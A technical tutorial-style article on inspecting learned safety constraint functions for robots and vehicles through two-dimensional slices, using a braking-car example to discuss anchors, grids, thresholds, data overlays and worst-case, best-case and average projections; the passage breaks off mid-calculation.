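# Visualising learned safety constraints by plotting two-dimensional slices

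## What a learned constraint function is and why people plot it

A learned constraint function, usually a neural network, takes a description of a machine's situation and returns a number that rises with danger. The machine may be a robot, a car or a simulated body, and the description includes details such as positions, speeds, joint angles and the action the machine is about to take. Engineers fit the function to data instead of writing it by hand, and a controller or learning algorithm then uses it to rule out some situations while pursuing a task. Most of these functions have too many inputs to plot in full, so people inspect slices of them by fixing all but one or two inputs and plotting the function over those.

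Write x for the full list of inputs and c(x) for the constraint function. A threshold τ turns the number into a verdict: a state is unsafe when c(x) exceeds τ. The unsafe set is the set of all such states,

U = { x : c(x) > τ },

where "state" covers everything that c reads, including the action if the constraint depends on it. On a plot over two inputs the threshold is a contour line with the unsafe region on one side. Where to put that line is a decision. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, trained a network with outputs between −1 and 1 and drew the unsafe set at c > 0.6, a level they took to indicate a high probability of danger. A lower cut could only have enlarged the unsafe set, with no change to the network.

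Reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error to maximise a reward. In this field, "threshold" often refers to a second quantity, a budget ε for the average total of c that a policy accumulates over a run. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when ε is zero and soft when ε is positive. Under a soft constraint, a policy may pass through a state with a very high c if it does so rarely enough. Because the budget applies to whole runs, it has no contour on a plot of c. "Threshold" below always means τ.

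### Why engineers learn constraints

Some limits are easy to write down, such as a cap on the torque in a robot's joint, but others are awkward to formalise even though they are obvious to anyone. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or doing the dishes. A user can easily forget to state that rule because a human helper would never need to be told.

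Driving has many constraints of this kind. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) observes that human drivers keep to an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap that depend on traffic, weather and social norms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a highway merge. A small gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the gap must be larger in bad weather when the cars are fast and the road is sparse, so no single minimum distance suits both situations. The constraint must depend on distance, speed, congestion and weather together, and Yue and colleagues argue that prior knowledge alone rarely captures dependencies among so many variables. These dependencies also make the learned function hard to inspect, since a plot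 of distance against speed leaves out congestion and weather.

### Constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning, often called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers a constraint from demonstrations by an expert who obeys it. It usually also needs the task's reward, because it infers the constraint from rewards the expert passed up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. A lion occupies the lower bridge, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. A learner that knew only the reward for reaching the goal would take the lower bridge. The expert's detour is evidence that something is wrong with the lower bridge, but the data don't show what it is.

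Kim and colleagues set this up as a game between a policy and a constraint. The loop runs as follows.

1. Start from an initial constraint, for example one that forbids nothing.
2. Train a policy to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total of c within the budget.
3. Compare that policy's runs with the expert's and choose the constraint that best separates them, high where the learner goes and low where the expert goes.
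4. Return to step 2 with the new constraint, and stop when the learner behaves like the expert.

In symbols, let J(π, c) be the expected total of c over a run of policy π. Let π_E be the expert's policy and π_1, …, π_n the policies trained so far. Leaving aside a stabilising term, step 3 picks the c that maximises

(1/n) Σ_i [ J(π_i, c) − J(π_E, c) ].

Step 2 is itself a loop, in which the algorithm replaces the reward r with r − λc and raises the weight λ for as long as the policy exceeds its budget. The full method therefore has three nested optimisations, and Yue and colleagues note that a poor solution at one level can spoil the others.

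In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small grid world. With no constraint, the learner walks straight to the goal. The expert did not, so the algorithm marks a region on the straight path as forbidden. The next policy finds another shortcut that the expert never used, and the algorithm forbids a region there too. This repeats until the learner's path matches the expert's.

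For anyone who has to read a plot, step 3 matters most, because it determines what the numbers mean. In practice this step often trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. With a logistic classifier of unlimited flexibility, Qadri and colleagues show, the best answer is

c(x) = log( ρ_learner(x) / ρ_expert(x) ),

where each ρ measures how often that party visits x. If the learner visits a state ten times as often as the expert, the state scores about 2.3. Equal visits score zero, and a state that only the learner visits scores infinity, which a real network caps at some finite value. So a high c records avoidance by the expert relative to the learner, and it carries no information about how bad the harm would be. A cliff edge and a harmless lawn can receive the same value if the expert kept off both.

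The off-data region consists of the input combinations that neither party visited. The ratio there is zero over zero, but the network still returns a value, which is an extrapolation.

Even good data does not determine a unique constraint. Kim and colleagues point out that two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits explain the demonstrations equally well. They report that earlier methods often settled on the strictest candidate, which forbids everything the expert did not do. Their remedy is to pool demonstrations from many tasks that share one constraint, so that the experts together visit more states. Anwar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pushes the classifier to permit more, in order to find the smallest constraint that explains the data. Such remedies affect how a plot looks in regions the demonstrations do not cover, so a viewer needs to know which one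 the designers used before interpreting a broad safe region.

### Constraints from dynamics

In reachability analysis, by contrast, the engineer already knows the failure set (the states in which the failure has happened) and usually has a model of how the system moves. The analysis then identifies the other states that lead unavoidably to failure.

For a car driving towards a wall, the two inputs are the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The failure set is d < 0, where the front of the car is inside the wall. If the brakes can slow the car by at most b = 8 metres per second every second, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 25 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second. If the car is 15 metres from the wall at that speed, it hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states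 from which failure can no longer be avoided, including the failure set itself. Here it is the region d < v²/(2b).

The definition also covers disturbances, which are influences the controller can't control, and assumes the worst case. If a wet road may cut the braking to 5, the analysis assumes that it does, and the stopping distance at the same speed grows to 40 metres. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an air traffic example in which the failure set contains the states where two aircraft are within the required five miles of each other, and the second aircraft is treated as the disturbance. The paper also distinguishes the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains only states that can lead to failure at exactly the end of a time horizon. Safety analysis uses the tube because a collision before the end of the horizon also counts as a failure.

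To compute a tube, one first describes the failure set by a function g(x) that is negative inside it, typically the signed distance to its edge. The safety value function V(x) is then the lowest value of g that the system will ever reach from x, under the best control and the worst disturbance:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, min over future times of g.

V is negative exactly where failure is unavoidable, so its negative region is the tube. For the car and the wall, g = d and V = d − v²/(2b).

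The classical method solves a partial differential equation for V on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Qadri and colleagues used 200 grid points along each of three inputs, or 8 million points. A fourth input at the same resolution would bring the total to 1.6 billion. According to a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most 6 dimensions. Beyond that, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, in some cases by interacting with the system, without an explicit model. The survey lists published results for up to 112 dimensions. A learned V raises the same worries about extrapolation as a constraint learned from demonstrations.

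Qadri and colleagues connect the two traditions by showing that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. An expert who never hits the tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable, so demonstrations by someone avoiding the failure set are indistinguishable from demonstrations by someone avoiding the whole tube. The proof assumes a perfect solver and an expert who visits, with some probability, every state outside the tube. No finite set of demonstrations fully covers those states, so a constraint learned in practice approximates the tube at best. It also depends on the vehicle, because a car with weaker brakes has a larger tube around the same wall.

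### Which way the numbers point

Inverse constraint learning and reachability use different sign conventions for danger, and reachability papers also differ among themselves. In inverse constraint learning, a high c means forbidden, but many papers train a classifier or feasibility score φ that is near 1 for permitted behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour, then take c = 1 − φ. Most reachability papers follow Bansal and colleagues and treat values at or below zero as dangerous. Ganai and colleagues reverse this. Their value function is zero wherever the system can stay safe and positive elsewhere, so a plot of it is flat across the safe region and doesn't show how close the boundary is.

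| Quantity plotted | Used by | Unsafe when | Conversion to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or cost | Kim and colleagues, Qadri and colleagues | high | none |
| Classifier or feasibility score φ | Anwar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (benchmark) | near 0 | c = 1 − φ |
| Value function V, danger negative | Bansal and colleagues, Qadri and colleagues | below 0 | c = −V, τ = 0 |
| Value function V, danger positive | Ganai and colleagues | above 0 | c = V, τ = 0 |

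Throughout, higher values of c mean more danger, and a state x is unsafe when c(x) > τ. "Safety value function" refers to the version that is negative inside the tube, so its sign convention is the opposite of c's.

### From many inputs to a slice

The car in the experiments of Qadri and colleagues has 3 inputs: two coordinates and a heading. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a simulated pendulum with 4 observed inputs and a highway driving task with 76. They reward the pendulum for moving left but forbid it to go too far that way. They built the highway task from recorded vehicle tracks, with constraints on speed and distance. Anwar and colleagues use a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which has 113 state inputs plus 8 for its actions. The true constraint in their experiment limits how far the robot may move backwards and depends on only one of these inputs.

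One way to avoid the problem is to give the constraint fewer inputs. Kim and colleagues restricted some of their constraints to a linear function of the robot's velocity or position, partly so that they could plot the result. This works when the designer already knows which inputs matter, but otherwise the viewer has to plot slices.

Split the inputs into two groups, x = (s, h). The shown inputs s vary along the axes of the plot, and the hidden inputs h are all the rest. Choose an anchor a, a complete set of values for the hidden inputs, and set h = a. The slice is the function

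s ↦ c(s, a),

and its unsafe region, { s : c(s, a) > τ }, is the cross-section of the unsafe set at that anchor. (Most papers on reinforcement learning use s for the state and a for the action, so the letters need care when moving between the two.) Averaging over the hidden inputs or taking the maximum over them are alternatives to fixing them.

In the braking car example, the choice of anchor can change whether a point appears safe. If the constraint takes the available braking b as a third input, then c(d, v, b) = v²/(2b) − d, with τ = 0, and a plot of distance and speed has to fix b. At a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20, c is −5 (safe) in the slice anchored at b = 8 and 10 (unsafe) in the slice anchored at b = 5, and both plots are correct. With 113 inputs, there are 6,328 possible pairs of axes, and each pair leaves 111 other values to fix.

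People plot learned constraints because the usual scores do not describe the function itself. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues, for instance, trains a policy under the learned constraint, then measures how much reward the policy collects and how often it violates the true constraint. This tests the learned constraint only in the states the policy visits. Kim and colleagues consider that enough for many purposes. They think recovering the true constraint everywhere is too strong a goal, since a policy needs correct values only in the states its rewards lead it to visit. Their argument holds as long as future tasks resemble the training tasks. But someone who plans to reuse the constraint on a new task, or has to approve it before anyone knows where the machine will go, needs to look at the function directly.

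Such a viewer asks three questions about a slice. The first is whether the constraint forbids what it should. A constraint learned from demonstrations should be compared with the tube, so a forbidden region that extends well beyond the tree on the side from which the car approaches may be right. The second is whether the constraint forbids too much. An overly strict constraint can produce a perfect safety record by stopping the machine from doing its job, and on a plot it appears as unsafe area where no hazard exists. The third is where the constraint was never tested. The colours of a slice continue smoothly into the off-data region, so the viewer can answer this only by checking where the training data lie.

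## Drawing one slice, step by step

To draw a slice, one picks two inputs for the axes, fixes the rest at an anchor, evaluates the constraint function on a grid and marks where the result crosses the threshold. The braking car can serve as the example at every step, now with a driver who needs T seconds to react and a road with friction coefficient μ. As before, v is the speed in metres per second and d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The constraint function is

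c(d, v, μ, T) = v²/(2μg) + vT − d,

with g = 9.81 and a threshold of 0. The first term is the earlier braking distance with b = μg, and the second is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, so c is the number of metres by which the car would overshoot. This formula is a hand-made stand-in for a network. Nobody trained it, and anyone can check a plot of it by hand. (Reaction time often goes by the letter τ, but τ already stands for the threshold.)

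### Choosing the shown inputs

Axes with a physical meaning let the viewer compare the boundary with something familiar. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) plots a learned safety value function for a racing car over its position on the track, with the speed fixed at 10.5 metres per second, and draws the zero contour over the track edges. The plot shows that a car at that speed must either cut close to the inside of the bend or slow down before reaching it.

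Another option is to use the inputs the constraint should depend on as the axes. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues plotted each learned constraint against the feature they had used to define the true one, such as the robot's x position. They did not tell the learner which feature that was. These are the right axes for testing whether training recovered a known rule. Outside a benchmark, the designer has to guess the feature, and the plot shows only the dangers the designer thought of.

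Measuring how much c changes with each variable can correct such a guess. For the braking car at 20 metres per second, lowering μ from 0.8 to 0.3 raises c by 42.5 metres, and raising T from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds raises it by 20 metres, so friction should have either an axis or several anchors. Sensitivity indices compare variables more systematically. The example still plots d against v and hides μ and T, because a driver can see and change d and v.

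An axis doesn't have to be one of the network's inputs. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the probability that a car gets close to a target drift, which is an unstable equilibrium, before it loses control. They drew one slice over sideslip angle and yaw rate and another over the car's position and heading errors relative to its path. Their state variables include the forward and sideways velocities but not sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it travels. Redrawing the first slice therefore means converting each sideslip angle back into two velocities, which requires another choice, such as holding the forward velocity fixed.

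### Choosing the anchor

Plotting software usually anchors a slice at a typical value of each hidden input. *plotmo* (Milborrow, 2026), a package for the R statistics language, plots many kinds of fitted model. By default, it fixes each numeric input at its median and each categorical input at its most frequent value, according to its manual. The R function *ggslice_projection*, which slices a dataset rather than a model, centres the slice on the mean. These defaults are reproducible and require no judgement, so they suit a first look.

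They treat each input separately, so the resulting combination may never occur. Suppose half the recorded drives took place on dry asphalt with μ = 0.8 and half on packed snow with μ = 0.3. The mean is 0.55. With T = 0.5, a slice at that mean puts the boundary for 20 metres per second at 47.1 metres, which is wrong for both roads.

Other means are physically impossible. If a robot passes a pillar on the left in half its demonstrations and on the right in the other half, its mean position is inside the pillar. Medians can fail too. Many networks receive the weather as three inputs, with one set to 1 and the others to 0. If sun, rain and snow are equally common, the median of each input is 0, so the anchor represents no weather and the whole slice lies in the off-data region.

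A recorded state is safer because its hidden values occurred together and at least one data point lies on the slice. To find recorded states that are also typical, *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan, 2021) groups the data into clusters and anchors slices at medoids, the records closest overall to the other members of their clusters. In a housing dataset with 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables, slices through medoids had 25.4 records nearby on average, compared with 16.0 for slices through randomly chosen records.

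A known hard case is a better anchor than a typical one for finding failures. *Contract2Reach* (2026) plots a simulated drone's height against its vertical speed in six slices, each anchored at a different control gain. At a gain of 0.48, the drone's controls are too weak to counteract gravity, and only a thin region of states avoids failure over the time horizon. A competing method missed that region entirely in every training run except the one with the largest learning rate. A single slice at an easier gain would not have revealed this. For debugging a running machine, the natural anchor is its current state, because the slice then shows how far each plotted input can change before the machine crosses the boundary.

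Zero is often a bad value for velocities that the slice doesn't show. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a network trained to score the safety of a simulated robot's state as the robot drives to a goal among hazards, with low scores for danger. Across three layouts, the rank correlation between the score and the distance to the nearest hazard was 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20. When the experimenters set the velocity to zero in the same states, the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.15. The network had learned to judge position and motion together, so someone who mapped it only at zero velocity could easily conclude that it had hardly learned where the hazards were.

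If the constraint also takes the action as an input, the anchor must cover the action too. One can hold the action at its recorded value or let the policy choose it at each grid point. The second option shows the constraint's value for the action the machine would take at each point, but the plot then changes whenever the policy changes.

For the braking car, the two anchors are records from an imagined driving log. One is from dry asphalt, with μ = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and the other is from packed snow, with μ = 0.3 and the same reaction time.

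### Setting the range and the grid

By default, *plotmo* limits each axis to the range of the training data, which excludes the worst extrapolation. In van Liere and van Wijk's *Visualization of Multi-Dimensional Scalar Functions Using HyperSlice*, the user instead sets a width w for each input, and the axis extends w/2 on either side of the anchor's value. This is useful for closely examining the region around one state.

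Slices meant for comparison need the same axes, long enough to show the boundary in each. For speeds up to 30 metres per second, the dry boundary never rises above 72.3 metres, so it fits on a gap axis from 0 to 100 metres. The snow boundary exceeds 100 metres at speeds above 22.8 metres per second. A gap axis from 0 to 180 metres fits both.

The grid has to be finer than the smallest feature that matters. For plots over two inputs, *plotmo* uses 20 × 20 points, which is sometimes too few for contour and image plots, according to its manual. On the braking axes, that grid would space the points 9.5 metres apart in gap and 1.6 metres per second apart in speed. This works well enough for a smooth formula, but a network can change quickly between grid points. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), slices of a network built from sine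 functions show severe ripples near a complicated safety boundary. A coarse grid can skip over such ripples or turn them into a false pattern. If doubling the number of points along each axis moves the contour, the original grid was too coarse.

For some networks, the boundary can be computed exactly. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is linear within each of many small regions. *SplineCam* (2023) enumerates those regions on a bounded two-dimensional slice and computes the decision boundary inside each one, so the result does not depend on grid spacing. It requires a network made of linear pieces, which rules out the sine network.

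### Evaluating the function

The plot's axes should be in physical units, but the network may expect its inputs in another form. Most errors at this step come from converting between the two, and they produce a plausible but wrong plot instead of an error message.

Training code often subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a standard deviation. The plotting code has to use the constants saved from training, not recompute them from the grid. If the training speeds had a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, a speed of 20 metres per second should be passed to the network as 1. If the raw 20 is passed in, the output is for a car travelling at 115 metres per second. Some training code also clips normalised inputs at a fixed limit, and the slice is flat beyond that limit.

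**Computed inputs.** The plotting code must recompute every input derived from d or v at every grid point. Suppose the network also receives the time gap d/v. At the dry anchor's recorded state, say 50 metres and 20 metres per second, this is 2.5 seconds. If the code leaves it at 2.5 while d and v vary, then for a car 10 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the network receives a time gap of 2.5 seconds when the true gap is 0.5.

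**Angles.** Headings of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, but their plain average is 180°, the opposite direction, which is another reason not to anchor at a mean. Many networks receive the cosine and sine of an angle instead. These must change together, so the axis should show the angle and the code should compute both from it. If the axis covers the full circle, the left and right edges of the plot must match. If they don't, and the network receives the raw angle, the mismatch is a real flaw in the learned constraint.

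The example uses a relative coordinate, the gap d, but a network might instead receive raw coordinates, the separate positions of the car and the obstacle. Relative coordinates suit a danger that moves with another object, and raw coordinates suit one fixed in place, like the edge of a racetrack. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) lets the constraint be defined in any space that a known function computes from the states and controls. With raw inputs, a viewer can check what the network has learned by plotting the same gap at two places along a straight, uniform road. If the two slices differ, the network has tied the danger to a location, perhaps the stretch of road where the demonstrations took place.

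All of these conversions have the same form. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, places a conversion in front of the trained model, so the model does not need retraining. If f is the model and S turns its inputs into the coordinates one wants to plot, the plotted function is f(S⁻¹(w)), where w is a point in the new coordinates. The same method can plot the function along a straight line between two chosen states, with every input changing at once.

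In pseudocode, the procedure for the braking car is as follows.

```
anchor = one recorded state, in physical units
for v in 200 values from 0 to 30:
    for d in 200 values from 0 to 180:
        x = copy of anchor
        x.v = v
        x.d = d
        recompute the inputs that depend on v or d
        C[d, v] = network(normalise(x))

colour the plot by C − τ, with white at zero
draw the contour C = τ
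for each training state y:
    r = distance between the hidden inputs of y and anchor
    if r < σ:
        draw a dot at (y.v, y.d) with size 1 − r/σ
```

A grid with n points per axis requires n² function evaluations, so this slice takes 40,000 and both anchors take 80,000. An ordinary computer can run 40,000 inputs through a small network in one batch, usually in less than a second, so reducing the number of evaluations for a single slice is seldom worthwhile.

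### Drawing the contour and the colours

The contour at τ is the most important line on the plot. Plotting software draws it by finding the grid cells whose corner values lie on both sides of τ and interpolating between those corners.

The colour scale should be centred on τ, with a neutral colour at τ and a different hue on each side. If the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, the neutral colour falls halfway between them, which may be deep inside the unsafe set. A few extreme values can also take up most of the scale. For the braking car, c runs from −180 to 168 on the snow slice, and limiting the scale to values between −50 and 50 keeps differences near the boundary visible. Both slices need the same limits so that each colour represents the same value in both.

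The scale also needs a label showing which end is dangerous, because sign conventions differ. The heat map in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), for instance, uses 0 (red) for forbidden and 1 (blue) for permitted.

### Reading the two braking slices

The boundary on each slice is the curve d = v²/(2μg) + vT, with the unsafe region below it.

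| Speed (m/s) | Boundary on dry asphalt, μ = 0.8 (m) | Boundary on packed snow, μ = 0.3 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| 20 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| 30 | 72.3 | 167.9 |

Someone who sees only the dry slice will find that a gap of 50 metres at 20 metres per second is well inside the safe region, with 14.5 metres to spare. They might approve a rule that cars at that speed keep 50 metres away. On snow, the same car is 28 metres short of the distance it needs and hits the obstacle at 12.8 metres per second. The dry plot is correct, but neither axis shows that friction matters.

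The snow slice misleads in the opposite direction. It forbids 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and a viewer thinking only of dry roads could reject the constraint as far too strict. The title of every slice should therefore include the anchor's values.

### Overlaying nearby data

Overlaying the training data shows which parts of the contour lie in the off-data region. The overlay should include only states whose hidden inputs are close to the anchor's, because a dry-road record gives no evidence about the snow slice, even if its gap and speed fall in the middle of the plot.

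To measure how close each record is to the anchor, O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, first rescale each numeric hidden input to a standard deviation of 1, so that an input measured in large numbers cannot dominate the distance. They then leave out records whose distance r from the anchor exceeds a cut-off σ. In their later paper, Hurley and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity score, max(0, 1 − r/σ), and draw points with lower scores more faintly. On a coloured map, where faded points are hard to see, they shrink the points instead.

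Suppose μ has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the driving log and σ = 1. A record with μ = 0.7 and T = 0.5 is half a standard deviation from the dry anchor and appears at half size. A record with μ = 0.3 is 2.5 standard deviations away and doesn't appear.

In Python, mlxtend's *plot_decision_regions* function provides a simpler version for classifiers. The user sets a fixed value and a width around it for each input that isn't plotted, and the function overlays only the training points within these widths.

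The overlay can reveal when a model is extrapolating. O'Connell and colleagues fitted a model of children's lung capacity to data on age, height, gender and smoking. In a slice anchored at six-year-old girls, the model predicted higher lung capacity for smokers. The overlay showed no smokers near that slice, since six-year-olds don't smoke, so the prediction was extrapolation.

The snow slice can fail in this way. If the drivers in the log were sensible, nearly all the snow records have speeds below, say, 12 metres per second. A recorded anchor guarantees data only at its own speed and gap. The formula is still correct at 25 metres per second on snow because it is physics, but a network trained on that log would be extrapolating there, and the only sign of this on the plot would be the missing dots. *Certified Safety Curation* is stricter. Its maps average the robot's score over the states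 the robot visited, and any cell with fewer than 25 visits is left grey.

With many hidden inputs, few records are close to any anchor. Hurley and colleagues also anchored slices at random records from 2,000 rows of simulated data with 15 independent, normally distributed variables, and the average slice had 1.0 record nearby, which was the anchor itself. Real data cluster more, but for a robot with 111 hidden inputs the overlay may be almost empty. Widening σ brings in more points, but they are less similar to the anchor. If it is known which hidden inputs noticeably affect c, it is better to measure distance only over those. An older *plotmo* manual page on RDocumentation cautions that each graph covers only a thin slice of the data and that "over-interpretation is a temptation".

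### Moving the threshold

For the braking car, c is in metres and zero means that the car stops exactly at the obstacle, so raising the threshold to 5 moves the boundary by 5 metres. Many learned constraints have no such reference point. For example, *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) represents the constraint as a network that ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zero is then the bottom of the scale, and there is no particular reason to treat the middle value, 0.5, as the limit of safety.

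To see what this does to a plot, pass the braking formula through a sigmoid,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−c/k)),

where k, in metres, sets how gradually the output rises. Two networks with different k agree perfectly at a threshold of 0.5 and diverge elsewhere. On the dry slice at 20 metres per second, the boundary lies at these gaps.

| Threshold on p | Boundary with k = 2 (m) | Boundary with k = 10 (m) |
|---|---|---|
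| 0.1 | 39.9 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.9 | 31.1 | 13.5 |

With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.9, the plot marks a gap of 13.5 metres as barely safe, although the car covers 10 of those metres before the driver touches the brake. Drawing contours for several thresholds on the same slice shows where the choice of threshold matters. It has little effect where the contours run close together, but it largely determines the unsafe set where they spread out.

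If a controller already applies a threshold, the plot should use it. Otherwise, one can choose the value that permits, for example, 99% of the expert's states in demonstrations held back from training, provided the expert was safe in them. Van Liere and van Wijk offer a third option, which is to draw a contour through every point with the same value as the anchor. If experts agree that the anchor state is only just acceptable, the contour shows which other states the network gives the same value.

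A small change in the threshold can have large practical effects. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports tests of SQRL on a robot manipulation task. SQRL is an earlier method that blocks actions when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, the robot failed to complete the task in 4% of trials. At 0.05, it failed to complete the task in 70%, and safety improved only slightly.

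## What to do with the inputs that are not shown

One can let the hidden inputs vary, instead of fixing them at one anchor, and plot a summary of the results. The right summary depends on the purpose. Someone approving a minimum gap between cars needs to know whether any road surface makes that gap unsafe, while someone describing how a network usually behaves may want an average.

Every summary requires a decision about how far the hidden inputs may vary. Call one complete list of hidden values a setting, and write H for the set of settings the viewer allows. Some summaries also need a probability for each setting, or a list of recorded settings h_1, …, h_N from the training data. For the braking car, let friction μ lie anywhere from 0.2 (very slippery) to 0.9 (dry) and reaction time T anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, with all combinations equally likely. At 20 metres per second, v²/(2g)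 is 400/19.62 = 20.39, so the constraint function becomes

c = 20.39/μ + 20T − d.

### Worst case and best case

The worst-case projection plots the maximum of c over the allowed settings, and the best-case projection plots the minimum:

c_max(s) = max over h in H of c(s, h)

c_min(s) = min over h in H of c(s, h)

If the maximum exceeds the threshold, at least one setting makes the point unsafe. If the minimum exceeds it, every setting does. A slice tests only its anchor a. As long as a belongs to H, c(s, a) is one of the candidates for both the maximum and the minimum, so at every point

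c_min(s) ≤ c(s, a) ≤ c_max(s).

The unsafe region of any such slice therefore contains the best-case unsafe region and lies inside the worst-case one. This does not hold for an anchor outside H, such as one where the driver takes 2 seconds to react.

For the braking car, c falls as friction rises and grows with reaction time, so both extremes lie at corners of the allowed range.

- In the best case, μ = 0.9 and T = 0.5, and the boundary is 20.39/0.9 + 20 × 0.5 = 22.7 + 10 = 32.7 metres.
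- In the worst case, μ = 0.2 and T = 1.5, and the boundary is 20.39/0.2 + 20 × 1.5 = 101.9 + 30 = 131.9 metres.

The two earlier slices fall in between, at 35.5 metres on dry asphalt and 78.0 metres on snow.

The two projections together divide a plot into three zones. At 20 metres per second, a gap below 32.7 metres is unsafe in every setting and a gap above 131.9 metres is safe in every setting. For gaps in between, safety depends on the road and the driver. Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2017) used this construction in *Profile extrema for visualizing and quantifying uncertainties on excursion regions* to study coastal flooding near La Rochelle in France. Their simulator's five inputs are the heights of the tide and the storm surge, and three timings. One run takes 30 to 60 minutes, so they fitted a statistical model to 200 runs and computed the projections from that. The first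 plots showed that some of the offshore conditions did not affect whether the flooded area exceeded a threshold.

A wide middle zone can mean that the axes are badly chosen. Azzimonti and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input formula that stays below its threshold over 87% of a square. Worst-case projections onto the original inputs ruled out danger in only 44% of the square. Projections onto two rotated axes, aligned with the directions in which the formula varies, ruled it out in 79%.

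With several worst-case projections, a state is safe if it lies outside the unsafe region in any one of them, because an unsafe state would be marked unsafe on every plot. A state marked unsafe on every plot may still be safe, since a different setting of the hidden inputs may be responsible for each mark. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) use projections to split a reachability problem into smaller ones with fewer inputs, and point out that projecting the failure set in this way can make the computed danger region too large but never too small.

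### The average

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of c over the hidden inputs. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give the usual estimate, which in the notation used here is

PD(s) = (1/N) Σ_i c(s, h_i).

At each grid point, every record contributes its hidden values, whatever its own shown values were.

For the braking car, the average of 1/μ is ln(0.9/0.2)/0.7 = 1.504/0.7 = 2.149, and the average of T is 1. The average of c is therefore zero at a gap of 20.39 × 2.149 + 20 × 1 = 43.8 + 20 = 63.8 metres. A slice that fixes friction and reaction time at their averages (0.55 and 1 second) puts the boundary at 57.1 metres. The two boundaries differ because braking distance grows steeply as friction falls, so slippery roads raise the average by more than good roads lower it.

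At a gap of 63.8 metres, the average overshoot is zero only because spare room in some settings cancels collisions in others. In the best setting the car stops with 31.1 metres to spare, and in the worst it needs another 68.1 metres. The average can describe typical behaviour, such as how quickly c usually falls as the gap widens, but it cannot show that a region is safe, because spare room on a dry road does not prevent a collision on ice.

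An average can also hide an input's effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to the results of a depression trial with 156 patients. The partial dependence plot showed no difference between an antidepressant and cognitive therapy, but for individual patients the model predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction on the depression scale. It tended to predict better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones, so the effects cancelled in the average.

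The average boundary also depends on the scale of c. Passing c through an increasing function and converting the threshold to match doesn't move the slice, worst-case or best-case boundaries, but it can move the average boundary, because averaging uses the size of each value. With the sigmoid from the previous section and a threshold of 0.5, the average boundary moves towards 58.0 metres as k shrinks. If a network ends in a sigmoid, the position of a contour on its partial dependence plot therefore depends partly on how sharply the sigmoid rises.

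Partial dependence combines shown and hidden values that may never occur together. In health records, for example, the calculation would include children as tall as the tallest adult (Britton, 2019, *VINE*). In the driving log where everyone slows down on snow, the average at 25 metres per second still pairs that speed with the snow records. A developer could alter the network at such points to make the plot look harmless, without affecting its behaviour on realistic states. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, argue that including such points is a problem for someone studying behaviour on realistic data, but can be the right choice for someone testing how the model responds outside that data.

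### The unsafe share

Averaging the verdicts instead of the values gives the share of hidden settings that are unsafe:

q(s) = (number of recorded settings with c(s, h_i) > τ) / N.

If the allowed settings have a known distribution, q(s) is the probability that a random setting is unsafe. Rescaling c doesn't change q(s), and spare room in one setting can't cancel a collision in another.

At the average boundary of 63.8 metres, the calculation for the braking car has three steps.

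1. For a given reaction time, the car collides if μ < 20.39/(63.8 − 20T). This cut-off rises from 0.38 at T = 0.5 to 0.60 at T = 1.5.
2. The average cut-off over all reaction times is (20.39/20) × ln(53.8/33.8) = 0.474.
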